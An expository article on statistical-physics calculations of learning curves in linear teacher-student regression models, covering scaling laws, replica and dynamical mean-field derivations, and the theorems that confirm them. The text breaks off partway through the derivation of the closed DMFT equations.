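# Statistical-physics predictions of learning curves in linear teacher-student models, and how they compare with proved bounds

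## What is the linear teacher-student model, and what is its learning curve?

The linear teacher-student model is a simple artificial learning problem whose right answer is known in advance. A fixed linear rule, the teacher, turns each input into a label and adds some noise. Training adjusts the weights of a second linear rule, the student, to fit a finite number of these labelled examples. The student's average squared error on a new example is called the population risk or test error. A learning curve plots this error against the number of examples, the number of weights or the length of training.

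Statistical physicists calculate learning curves with tools from the theory of disordered materials, but their standard derivations are not proofs. Statisticians prove upper and lower bounds on the error that these curves describe. Comparing the calculations with the bounds requires a common description of the model.

### Why a linear model

Interest in the model has grown because, across many vision and language tasks, the test loss of large neural networks falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fit the loss at a fixed dataset size with a constant plus a term proportional to M^(-p), where M is the number of parameters, and use the same form for data at a fixed model size. The constant is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and fits that omit it can underestimate the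 exponent by more than a factor of two. For language models, one well-known fit gave exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later refit gave 0.35 and 0.37, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*. The exponents need not be universal, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out.

We can derive such exponents from first principles for a linear model, but not yet for a full-size language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of linearizing a network. A deep linear network is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters. The teacher-student model is of the other kind, which is linear in its parameters but can have features that depend nonlinearly on the data. It is a fair description of a very wide network whose weights barely move during training.

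The linear theories may predict power laws only because they assume them. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this assumption is necessary by training two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walk contains any power law, but the loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of about 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data. The linear model therefore describes one mechanism that produces scaling laws, but probably not the only one.

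The model predates this interest. Around 1990, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz solved the whole course of training for a student with one weight per input feature and all features equally strong. They found that with clean labels, the final error reaches zero once there are as many examples as features. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), they extended the calculation to examples that contain errors.

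### The teacher and the student

An input reaches the model as a vector x of D features, where D may be infinite. The teacher has a fixed weight vector w∗ and produces the label

y = w∗·x + ε,

where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on x. The student never receives x itself. It receives M random mixtures of the features, the entries of Ax, where A is an M × D matrix whose entries the theorist draws at random once and then leaves alone. Its prediction is

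f(x) = v·(Ax) = (Aᵀv)·x,

and training changes only the M numbers in v. Statisticians call A a sketch; random projection is the other common name.

In the second way of writing f, the student's effective weights are w = Aᵀv. If M is smaller than D, these weights always lie in a random M-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional weight space, whatever v is. The teacher's weights will almost never lie in that subspace, so the student cannot copy the teacher exactly even with unlimited data. Raising M enlarges the subspace, which makes M a linear stand-in for the width of a network.

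Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, motivate A by describing the features of a finite network as combinations of the features that an infinitely wide one would have. The form of A is generally unknown for a real network. They choose independent random entries because this makes the mathematics tractable and because the student approaches the infinite-width model as M grows.

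### Modes, and what makes a target hard

The features usually vary together, and the covariance matrix H = E[xxᵀ] records how. Its eigenvectors give a set of axes along which the data vary independently of one another, at least for Gaussian data. These are the eigenmodes. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the data along mode k, with the modes ranked from strongest to weakest. In these coordinates the population risk of a student with effective weights w is

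R(w) = σ² + Σ_k λ_k (w_k − w∗_k)².

An error in a weight costs the student in proportion to how much the data vary along that mode. So two lists of numbers describe the task: the eigenvalues λ_k, and the products λ_k(w∗_k)², which give the share of the label's variance that enters through each mode. The model's power-law version assumes

λ_k = k^(-α) and λ_k(w∗_k)² = k^(-β),

with α and β both above 1 so that the sums stay finite. The spectral exponent α belongs to the inputs alone. The task exponent β also involves the target, and a larger β means an easier one, because less of the signal sits in weak modes. In the statistics literature these assumptions go by the names of capacity and source conditions. When β = α the teacher puts equal weight on every mode.

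When α = 1.5, for example, a target with β = 2 is easy to learn and one with β = 1.1 is hard. The first 10 modes carry 94% of the easy target's variance but only 25% of the hard one's. After 1,000 modes, less than 0.1% of the easy target's variance remains, compared with 47% of the hard one's. The inputs are the same in both cases, but the hard teacher's weights grow with k, so the faint input directions contribute much of the target's variance.

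Real image tasks look more like the hard target. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, decomposed two such tasks into the modes of a kernel, a fixed and very large set of nonlinear features used for linear regression. Their estimates correspond to β ≈ 1.36 for telling odd from even handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and β ≈ 1.07 for sorting the small photographs of CIFAR10 into two groups of classes. Bordelon and colleagues measured a residual network at initialization on the task of separating animate from inanimate objects. They obtained α ≈ 2.0, and β ≈ 1.15 from the unexplained part of the target.

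Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, see no firm reason to expect a straight power law in practice, but they found it a reasonable fit for several datasets and kernels. They fitted the exponents to the data alone, not to the learning curves, and these exponents matched the measured decay of the error very well. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, do not use power laws. They predict the curves on several image datasets from the covariance of the raw images and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. Their approximation of the modes can be proved in limiting cases for Gaussian data, but its success on images is an empirical finding.

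### Four ways to train the student

All the training methods here start from v = 0 and reduce the squared error on the n training examples. They differ in which examples each step uses.

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses all of them. Each of its L steps makes the update

v ← v − (γ/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) Ax_i,

where γ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of tiny steps, in which v moves continuously and the natural clock is t = γL. The main predictions of Bordelon and colleagues concern gradient flow.

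One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example for a single step and then discards it, so the number of steps L equals the number of samples n. Because every example is new, the gradient at each step is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. Lin and colleagues (2024) prove their bounds for this algorithm with a step size that halves at regular intervals, roughly log n times, so their formulas contain n/log n where one might expect n.

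Multi-pass SGD also uses one example per step, but picks it at random from the n stored ones, so L can exceed n. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) analyse this method in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* and note that it differs slightly from the usual practice of shuffling the dataset and going through it in order. With independent picks, one example may be used twice before another is used at all. Averaged over the picks, the weights of multi-pass SGD equal those of GD with the same data and step sizes, so multi-pass SGD is GD plus noise. A GD step takes about n times as much computation as an SGD step.

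Mini-batch SGD lies between these cases. In *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026) let each step average gradients over a batch whose size may change during training. In the multi-pass version, using all n examples in every batch is exactly GD.

### Where the error comes from

The population risk of a trained student splits into parts with different causes.

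The noise floor σ² is the variance of the label noise. No student can beat it, and nothing about the training changes it.

The approximation error is the extra risk of the best predictor that M mixtures allow. It depends on the width and the two spectra, but not on the number of samples or training steps.

Bias is the additional error of the average trained student, where the average is over possible training sets. It comes mostly from stopping early. Gradient descent learns strong modes first and needs a time of order 1/λ_k to learn mode k, so after a time t it has barely learned the modes with λ_k much smaller than 1/t. In one-pass SGD, the training time is proportional to the number of samples, so more data reduces the bias.

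Variance is the scatter around that average caused by noisy labels and the random draw of the training sample. It falls as n grows, and it rises with the number of modes the student has fitted, because each fitted mode picks up some noise along with the signal. In multi-pass SGD, the random choice of examples at each step adds a separate term, which Lin, Wu and Bartlett call the fluctuation error and which vanishes as the step size goes to zero.

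Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that a standard statistical bound contains a variance term that grows with the size of the model, so beyond some size, a larger model should do worse. The scaling laws fitted to measurements on large networks have no such term, which seems to contradict the bound. In a linear model, one can calculate how large the variance term is in each regime.

Two differences in definition can make results seem to disagree when they don't. Excess risk here means population risk minus σ², whereas Lin and colleagues (2024) subtract the risk of the best M-parameter predictor, which leaves out the approximation error. Bordelon and colleagues define bias as the error left after averaging over random projections as well as datasets. Averaging many students with different matrices A can give lower error than the best single student of the same width, so part of what statisticians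 call approximation error counts as variance in the physicists' accounts.

### One set of letters

The two 2024 papers use nearly the same alphabet for different things.

| Quantity | Here | Bordelon and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters (width) | M | N | M |
| Samples | n | P | N |
| Dimension of the teacher's features | D | M | d |
| Discrete training steps | L | t | N (one step per sample) |
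| Step size | γ | η | γ |
| Spectral exponent | α | b | a |
| Task exponent | β | a | b |
| Random projection | A | A | S |

The letters a and b swap meanings between the columns. Bordelon and colleagues also use α for the ratio of samples to teacher features (n/D here), which is unrelated to the spectral exponent. Both Lin, Wu and Bartlett and Chen and colleagues use the letters in the last column and write L for the number of steps in their multi-pass methods.

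### A value in a limit, an inequality at finite size

The risk is random because it depends on the draw of the dataset and the matrix A. The physicists' methods describe the limit where n, M and D all go to infinity with their ratios fixed. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) explains that in a large enough system, each variable behaves like an independent copy of one random process, and averages over all the variables stop fluctuating. The risk then settles on a definite value, which the theory predicts, including the constants. At finite size, this prediction is an approximation. Bordelon and colleagues expect the variance between draws to shrink like 1/n + 1/M, and their simulations stay close to the theoretical curves.

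In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) give a closed formula for the test error of regression on random features. They expect it to become exact in such a limit, and it agrees very closely with experiments at modest sizes. The formula assumes that replacing the modes with independent Gaussian variables doesn't change the average error, which they prove in certain settings and check numerically in others. These results don't guarantee a margin of error at a specific size, such as n = 500.

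The main theorem of Lin and colleagues (2024) is a finite-sample bound that holds for every n and M, provided the step size is below a constant and the features are Gaussian. With a probability over the random projection that approaches 1 exponentially fast in M, the expected risk minus σ² lies between two constant multiples of an explicit expression in n, M and γ. The constants depend only on the exponents, and the theorem does not give their values. If the expression were 0.01 and the constants were 0.1 and 10, the expected risk minus σ² could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

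Comparing a prediction with a bound of this kind can therefore confirm or refute an exponent, but it gives little information about the height of the curve. The prediction and the bound may also apply in different regimes. Bordelon and colleagues derive each power law by letting one resource (time, samples or width) limit the error while the other two are infinite. The bound of Lin and colleagues is stronger in that it holds jointly in n and M, but it cannot separate the effects of steps and samples, because one-pass SGD ties the number of one to the number of the other.

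## How does the replica method predict the error of a fully trained model?

The calculation is simplest at the end of training, where time plays no part. Suppose for now that the student has unlimited width, so that it works with the teacher's D features directly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, then ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the training data as well as any other. A penalty on the length of the weights moves the end point to the minimum of

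E(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)² + r|w|².

Statisticians call this method ridge regression and the number r the ridge. As r shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches the point where training without a penalty ends, so a formula for every r covers training with and without the penalty.

The minimum is at ŵ = (XᵀX + nrI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the n training inputs and y lists their labels. Averaging the error of ŵ over random training sets is hard because the random matrix X appears inside an inverse.

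### Averaging over copies of the student

Physicists get around the inverse by treating E(w) as the energy of a physical system. At temperature T the system has weights w with probability density

p(w) = exp(−E(w)/T)/Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(w)/T) dw.

This is a Gibbs distribution, and Z is its partition function. As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on the lowest-energy state, or ground state, which is ŵ. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) explains that gradient descent with random noise of the right size converges to this distribution. The distribution is also the Bayesian posterior for a suitable prior on the weights.

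To extract the error, we add a small term h Σ_k λ_k(w_k − w∗_k)² to the energy. At zero temperature, the derivative of −T ln Z with respect to h at h = 0 is the excess risk of ŵ. The average excess risk therefore follows from the average of ln Z over training sets.

Averaging a logarithm is difficult, but averaging a whole-number power of Z is not. The replica trick uses the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim_{c→0} (⟨Z^c⟩ − 1)/c,

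where the angle brackets mean an average over training sets. For c = 3, Z³ is the partition function of three copies of the student that share one training set. The calculation then has four steps.

1. For a whole number c, average over Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. The errors of the c copies on one example are jointly Gaussian, with covariances Q_ab = Σ_k λ_k(w^a_k − w∗_k)(w^b_k − w∗_k) + σ². The n independent examples together contribute the factor det(I + 2Q/(nT))^(-n/2), so the data enter only through the c × c matrix Q.
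2. For a large system, a single value of Q dominates the remaining integral. Find it by maximizing the integrand.
3. Assume that the copies are interchangeable, so that all the diagonal entries of Q are equal and so are all the off-diagonal ones. Two unknown numbers remain.
4. The result is now a formula in c that makes sense for fractions too. Let c go to zero, and then T.

The off-diagonal entry is the average population risk. The gap g between a diagonal and an off-diagonal entry measures how much the weights fluctuate at temperature T. It determines an effective ridge κ = r(1 + 2g/(nT)), which stays finite as T goes to zero.

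Steps 2 to 4 are not a proof, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values elsewhere. For example, adding sin(πc) to ⟨Z^c⟩ would leave it unchanged at every whole number but add π to its slope at zero, which is the quantity being calculated.

The symmetry between copies is a guess. In some models of disordered magnets, for which physicists developed the method, the dominant Q is not symmetric between copies. The guess is plausible here because E(w) is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so the copies cannot settle into separate minima.

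The calculation also takes the limits in the wrong order. The replica identity requires taking c → 0 at fixed n, then n → ∞. The calculation instead finds the dominant Q for large n at fixed c, then takes c → 0. Swapping the two limits can change the result.

Other derivations give the same answer, which is one reason to trust it. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived it in two ways for noiseless labels. Their replica calculation starts from the inverse matrix and uses 1/Z = lim_{c→0} Z^(c−1) in place of the logarithm. Their other derivation adds training examples one at a time. Each new input x changes the inverse by a fraction whose denominator contains the quadratic form x·Gx, where G is the current inverse. They average the numerator and denominator separately, treat n as continuous, and solve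 the resulting differential equation. Both derivations give the same learning curves. Both are approximate, however, and they caution that the error in each mode may not depend only on the teacher's weight in that mode, as the formula predicts, in an exact treatment.

### The formula

With label noise included, the prediction has three ingredients. The effective ridge κ is the positive solution of

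κ = r + (κ/n) s₁, where s₁ = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ).

The number γ′ (which has nothing to do with the step size γ) is

γ′ = s₂/n, where s₂ = Σ_k λ_k²/(λ_k + κ)².

The population risk is then

R = (bias + σ²)/(1 − γ′), where bias = Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)² κ²/(λ_k + κ)².

The average student recovers the fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ) of the teacher's weight on mode k. It learns modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost fully and modes with eigenvalues far below κ hardly at all, so s₁, the sum of these fractions, is an effective number of learned modes. Rearranging the first equation gives s₁ = n(1 − r/κ). Without a ridge (r = 0), s₁ equals the number of examples n, although more than n modes are partly learned.

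The division by 1 − γ′ accounts for variance. Multiplying it out gives R = bias + σ² + γ′R. The risk R appears on both sides because the part of the signal that the student has not learned disturbs the fit in the same way as label noise. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe an equivalent problem in which a statistician observes every mode of the teacher directly, with Gaussian noise of variance R/n, and applies a ridge of κ instead of r. The error in this easier problem equals the predicted error in the original one.

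For a power-law spectrum λ_k = k^(-α) without a ridge, s₁ = n becomes Σ_k 1/(1 + κk^α) = n. When n is large, an integral approximates the sum, and the solution is

κ ≈ [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α n^(-α).

In the same limit γ′ tends to 1 − 1/α, so the factor 1/(1 − γ′) tends to α. The effective ridge thus falls as n^(-α) even with no explicit ridge, and the boundary between learned and unlearned modes moves out in proportion to n. The risk with clean labels falls as n^(-min(β−1, 2α)), the exponent that Bordelon and colleagues gave in 2020. For most targets the unlearned modes beyond k ≈ n dominate the risk and give β − 1. If β is above 2α + 1, the small shortfall on the strongest modes, which is of order κ², dominates and gives 2α.

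Their other exponent, min(β−1, 2α)/α, holds when the penalty stays fixed while the sum of squared errors grows with n. The ridge r, as defined here, then falls as 1/n. Because 1/n is much larger than n^(-α), κ falls at the same rate as r, and the student learns only about n^(1/α) modes.

### A worked example

When α = 2, the sums have closed forms, and without a ridge κ = (π/(2n + 1))² up to a negligible correction. If β = 2 as well, every teacher weight is 1 and the label's signal variance is π²/6 ≈ 1.64. For n = 10, the effective ridge κ is 0.0224. The average student has then learned 98% of the first weight, 48% of the seventh and 10% of the twentieth, and the fractions over all modes add up to 10.

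| n | Ridge r | κ | γ′ | Bias | Excess risk, σ² = 0 | Excess risk, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0224 | 0.475 | 0.118 | 0.224 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000244 | 0.498 | 0.0123 | 0.0244 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.00163 | 0.190 | 0.0317 | 0.0391 | 0.063 |

With clean labels, ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of 9.2, close to the factor of 10 that the exponent β − 1 = 1 gives for large n. With noisy labels, the error levels off because a student without a ridge also fits the noise, and the noise term σ²γ′/(1 − γ′) approaches (α − 1)σ² = 0.1. A ridge of 0.001 roughly halves the excess risk at n = 100. It reduces s₁ from 100 to about 38, which adds some bias but removes more variance.

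Without noise, the same ridge increases the error. The theorems on reused data describe how noise and regularization change the exponent in n.

The training error should be (r/κ)² times the test error. In the last row, this gives a training error of about 0.06 and a population risk of 0.16. Because r/κ can be estimated from the training inputs alone, we can estimate the test error from the measured training error without knowing the teacher. Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalized cross-validation, since the 1970s. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proved that it tracks the true test error uniformly over a range of ridges, under conditions on the features that I return to below.

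### Limited width and limited data together

For a student of finite width, the average is over both the data and the random projection A. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated this average without replicas. They expand it in a series, represent each term by a diagram, and keep only the diagrams that can be drawn without crossing lines, which dominate when n and M are both large. In their model, D is finite and the teacher's weights are random and equally strong on all modes (β = α). They found that raising M in step with n is optimal when the student has some regularization, and that the power laws break down once either M or n exceeds D.

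*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the replica results in a few lines of algebra. It treats the covariance of a finite sample as the true covariance multiplied by a random matrix. The S-transform, a function from the theory of large random matrices, describes how this multiplication changes the eigenvalues. On average, the random matrix has the same effect as multiplying the ridge by the S-transform. Random features multiply the covariance by a second random matrix, which increases the ridge again.

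The formulas of Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, reduce to the same picture. If the mixtures carry a factor 1/√M, their equations for the effective ridge are equivalent to

κ₁ = r/(1 − s₁/n) and κ = κ₁/(1 − s₁/M),

with s₁ and s₂ defined from κ as before. Limited data raise the ridge from r to κ₁, and limited width raises it from κ₁ to κ. The risk keeps its old form, (bias + σ²)/(1 − γ′), but with

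bias = κ² Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)²(1 + χλ_k)/(λ_k + κ)²,

γ′ = (M/n)[(1 − κ₁/κ)² + (κ₁/κ)² s₂/(M − s₂)],

where χ = [Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ)²]/(M − s₂).

As the width M goes to infinity, κ₁ and κ become equal, χ goes to zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With unlimited data, κ₁ goes to zero and the risk above the noise floor becomes the approximation error, κ Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)²/(λ_k + κ), where s₁ = M determines κ. In the worked example with n = 100, no ridge and noise-free labels, reducing the width from infinity to 20 raises the predicted error from 0.024 to 0.147.

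When the student has exactly as many parameters as examples (M = n), the risk grows as r^(-1/2) as the ridge r shrinks, and is infinite without a ridge. Such a student can only just fit the data, and needs very large weights to do so. This is the interpolation peak that experimenters also see in neural networks.

### What has been proved

The predicted risk is a deterministic equivalent, a fixed number that approximates the random error, and a proof has to bound the difference between the two. Cheng and Montanari did this for ridge regression in any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. They keep the data distribution fixed as n grows, whereas the proportional limit changes it along with n. Their bounds are relative to the prediction, so an error of 1% is informative however small the risk becomes, while an additive error of 0.01 would be useless for an excess risk of 0.001.

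Cheng and Montanari's key assumption is that the features, after rescaling to unit variance, are either independent with light tails or satisfy a similar concentration property. A quadratic form such as x·Gx then stays close to its average and can be replaced by it. Bordelon and colleagues made the same replacement as an approximation in 2020 when they averaged the denominator separately. For power-law spectra, and a ridge that keeps r/κ away from 0 and 1, Cheng and Montanari prove relative errors of about 1/n for the variance from label noise and 1/√n for the rest, up to slowly growing factors.

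The theorem for the bias requires Σ_k (w∗_k)²/λ_k to be finite, which for power laws means β > 2α + 1. This is exactly the range where the exponent has saturated at 2α, so the theorem does not cover any target whose predicted exponent is β − 1. The image tasks described earlier are far outside this range. Cheng and Montanari correctly regarded the condition as an artifact of their proof.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed it. For features with the same concentration property, their bound on the relative error is about 1/((nr)⁶√n) for every target of finite variance. They also extended the result to kernels, whose features rarely have this property. Their proof splits the modes into strong ones, which need only a weaker form of concentration, and weak ones, which together must act almost like an extra ridge that is the same for every example.

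Their conditions hold for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the relative error is always below about d^(-1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 24 this bound is 0.45 before any constants, so it guarantees very little. Their simulations at d = 24, with n up to 20,000, still follow the predicted curves closely, including several peaks. Their results on handwritten digits also follow the predictions closely, although nobody has verified the assumptions for that data.

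Defilippis and colleagues proved the formulas of the previous subsection for finite width, and thereby a conjecture of Simon and colleagues. The formulas have a relative error of about 1/√n + 1/√M, again up to slowly growing factors, with high probability over both the data and the random features. The proof assumes concentration for both. Many nonlinear features violate this assumption, but the linear teacher-student model with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian A satisfies it. In simulations with 500 synthetic examples and with 300 FashionMNIST clothing images, the measured errors lie on the predicted curves across a range of widths.

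None of these theorems fully covers the case without a ridge. For a power-law spectrum and M at least n, the error bound of Defilippis and colleagues vanishes for ridges down to about n^(-(α+1/12)). This is slightly below n^(-α), the size of κ when there is no ridge, so the theorem covers ridges too small to matter but not r = 0. At r = 0, Cheng and Montanari control the label-noise variance for such spectra, with a relative error of about n^(-1/15), but their bound on the bias has an error term larger than the bias. They simulated this case with Gaussian inputs and found the formula accurate there too.

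The theorems prove that the ratio of the true risk to the predicted risk tends to 1, so they are much sharper than bounds that hold only up to constant factors. They do leave the constants in their own error terms unspecified. For this static problem, the replica method's prediction, including its constants, is correct wherever the theorems apply.

### A ridge in place of a stopping time

Practitioners often stop training early instead of adding a penalty, and the two have similar effects. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance s, ridge regression with penalty r recovers a fraction s/(s + r) of the least-squares fit, and gradient flow stopped at time t recovers 1 − exp(−ts). These fractions are close when r = 1/t. At ts = 1, for example, they are 0.50 and 0.63. The penalty of 0.001 in the worked example corresponds to stopping at about t = 1,000.

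Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned this resemblance into a bound. Gradient flow at time t has no more bias than ridge regression with r = 1/t, since exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). Its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large, since 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985x/(1 + x). Its error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. This holds at every t and for any training inputs, when the error means the distance from the teacher's weights or the excess error on the training inputs.

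They proved the same factor for the excess risk on fresh inputs, the quantity of interest here, but only on average over teachers whose weights are random and equally strong in every direction. In power-law terms, this is an average over targets with β = α. Their argument fails for a fixed target, and they did not know whether the result still holds. With the best setting for each method, the average error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. The gap is smaller in practice. For 500 examples with 1,000 equally strong features, the two best errors differed by 0.4%, and the largest ratio at any t was 1.22.

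No similar bound holds in reverse, because ridge regression can do far worse than gradient flow. In a direction where ts = 10, ridge regression leaves a squared bias of 1/121 of the signal, while gradient flow leaves about two billionths. With plentiful data and power-law spectra, the bias under gradient flow falls as t^(-(β−1)/α) however easy the target is. Under ridge regression with r = 1/t, it can fall no faster than t^(-2), so the exponents agree only when β is below 2α + 1.

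## How does dynamical mean-field theory follow gradient descent through time?

The replica calculation gives the error of a student that has finished training. To predict the error at each time t during training, we need the weights at that time, which are hard to calculate because they depend on one another. All D weights learn from the same n examples, so a change in one weight alters the training errors, which determine how every other weight moves.

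Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces this coupled system with an equation for one typical weight. The influence of all the other weights reduces to a Gaussian random force and a memory term that depends on the weight's own past values.

Physicists developed dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) for spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, trace it to work by Sompolinsky and Zippelius in the early 1980s. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied it to networks of randomly connected neurons. *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model* (2017) derived the equations for a one-layer classifier with random inputs and random labels, a task with no rule to learn. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020),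 in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, extended that derivation to structured data and to SGD, which let them compute the test error over time. Their predictions for separating two Gaussian clouds of points already matched simulations in 500 dimensions. They described DMFT as a heuristic that mathematicians had justified in some cases. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) later proved a theorem covering SGD on Gaussian data.

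### The equations of training

The simplest case has D features of equal strength and unlimited width, so there is no random projection. Feature k of example i is x_ik/√D, where the x_ik are independent standard normal variables. Each feature therefore has variance 1/D, which keeps the variance of the label fixed as D grows. The teacher is scaled so that the signal in the label has variance 1. The number of examples n then enters only through the ratio δ = n/D.

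The derivation follows two sets of variables. The weight error h_k(t) = w∗_k − w_k(t) is the part of the teacher's weight that the student still lacks. The residual Δ_i(t) is the label of training example i minus the student's prediction. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

Δ_i(t) = (1/√D) Σ_k x_ik h_k(t) + ε_i,

dh_k/dt = −(1/(δ√D)) Σ_i x_ik Δ_i(t).

Training starts from zero weights, so h_k(0) = w∗_k. Because every eigenvalue is 1/D, learning takes a time of order D in the units of the earlier sections. Here t is the time used in those sections divided by D.

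Bordelon and Pehlevan keep the residuals as separate variables instead of substituting them into the second equation, because each equation then contains the random data only once, which makes the averaging much easier.

Two kinds of average describe the state of training. The correlation functions compare the system at two times:

C_h(t,s) = (1/D) Σ_k h_k(t)h_k(s) and C_Δ(t,s) = (1/n) Σ_i Δ_i(t)Δ_i(s).

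C_h(t,t) is the excess risk and C_Δ(t,t) is the training error. The response function R_h(t,s) is the change in a weight error at time t caused by a small kick to the same weight error at time s, divided by the size of the kick and averaged over all D weights. R_Δ(t,s) is the same quantity for the residuals. Both response functions are zero when t is earlier than s.

### Adding one feature

The cavity method compares the system with and without one of its elements. Add a feature, number 0, with values x_i0 on the training examples and a weight error h_0(t). It contributes x_i0 h_0(t)/√D to the residual of example i. The other weights react to this disturbance, and their reaction changes the residuals again. The total is

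Δ̃_i(t) = Δ_i(t) + (1/√D) Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ G_ij(t,s) x_j0 h_0(s) ds,

where Δ_i is the residual without the new feature and G_ij(t,s) is the response of residual i at time t to a small amount added to residual j at time s. In a linear model this expression is exact, because the reaction to a sum of disturbances is the sum of the reactions. In a nonlinear model it is only the leading term of an expansion.

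The new weight error obeys the same training equation as the others, with Δ̃_i in place of Δ_i:

dh_0/dt = −(1/(δ√D)) Σ_i x_i0 Δ_i(t) − (1/n) Σ_ij ∫₀ᵗ x_i0 G_ij(t,s) x_j0 h_0(s) ds.

The residuals in the first sum come from training without feature 0, so they are independent of the values x_i0. For given residuals, the sum is therefore a Gaussian variable with mean zero at each time. Its covariance between times t and s is

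(1/(δ²D)) Σ_i Δ_i(t)Δ_i(s) = C_Δ(t,s)/δ.

Inputs that are not Gaussian need the central limit theorem at this step, which makes the statement approximate at finite n.

The double sum is the memory term. Its entries with i = j contain x_i0², which averages to 1, so together they give the average response R_Δ(t,s). The entries with i ≠ j have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a remainder of order 1/√n. The derivation drops this remainder after estimating its typical size at one pair of times. A proof would have to bound it along the whole trajectory.

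The memory term arises because the weights have learned from the same inputs that now multiply them. Dandi and colleagues also work through a simpler derivation to show where it fails. It treats the inputs as independent of the trained weights from the start, so it produces only the Gaussian term.

### Adding one example

The same argument applies to the residuals. Add a training example, number 0, with inputs x_0k, label noise ε_0 and residual Δ_0(t). Its gradient pushes weight error k at the rate −x_0k Δ_0(t)/(δ√D). The weights move in response, which changes the prediction on the new example itself:

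Δ_0(t) = (1/√D) Σ_k x_0k h_k(t) + ε_0 − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ R_h(t,s) Δ_0(s) ds.

The h_k are the weight errors without the new example, so they are independent of its inputs, and the first sum is Gaussian with covariance C_h(t,s). To get the memory term, we again replace a double sum with its average, this time over features, and drop a remainder of order 1/√D.

For the student that has never trained on example 0, the first two terms are the error on a fresh input, and their variance is the population risk. The memory term is the reduction in error from training on the example. DMFT therefore predicts training and test error together, linked by R_h.

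### The closed equations

An added feature is no different from the D others, and an added example is no different from the n others. In a large system, every weight error should therefore behave like h_0 and every residual like Δ_0, so we can drop the subscripts:

dh/dt = u(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R_Δ(t,s) h(s) ds,

Δ(t) = v(t) + ε − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ R_h(t,s) Δ(s) ds.

The force u is Gaussian with covariance C_Δ(t,s)/δ, and v is Gaussian with covariance C_h(t,s). Averages over u, v and ε, written with angle brackets, replace the averages over features and examples:

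C_h(t,s) = ⟨h(t)h(s)⟩, C_Δ(t,s) = ⟨Δ(t)Δ(s)⟩,

R_h(t,s) = ⟨∂h(t)/∂u(s)⟩, R_Δ(t,s) = ⟨∂Δ(t)/∂v(s)⟩.

The equations must be solved self-consistently, because the correlations of Δ set the strength of the force on h, and the correlations of h set the strength of the random term in Δ. No quantity depends on later times, so one can solve the equations forward from t = 0. For nonlinear models, Mignacco and colleagues guess the correlation and response functions, simulate many random trajectories of the typical variable, recompute the functions from the trajectories, and repeat until the functions stop changing.

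The closure also assumes that C and R stop varying from one dataset to another as D grows, and that adding one feature or example does not change them in the limit. Both assumptions are plausible because C and R are averages over very many variables, but the cavity argument does not prove them.

### Solving for the responses

In the linear model the responses depend only on the elapsed time t − s. A Fourier transform then turns the memory integrals into products. With z for iω, where ω is the frequency, the closed equations give

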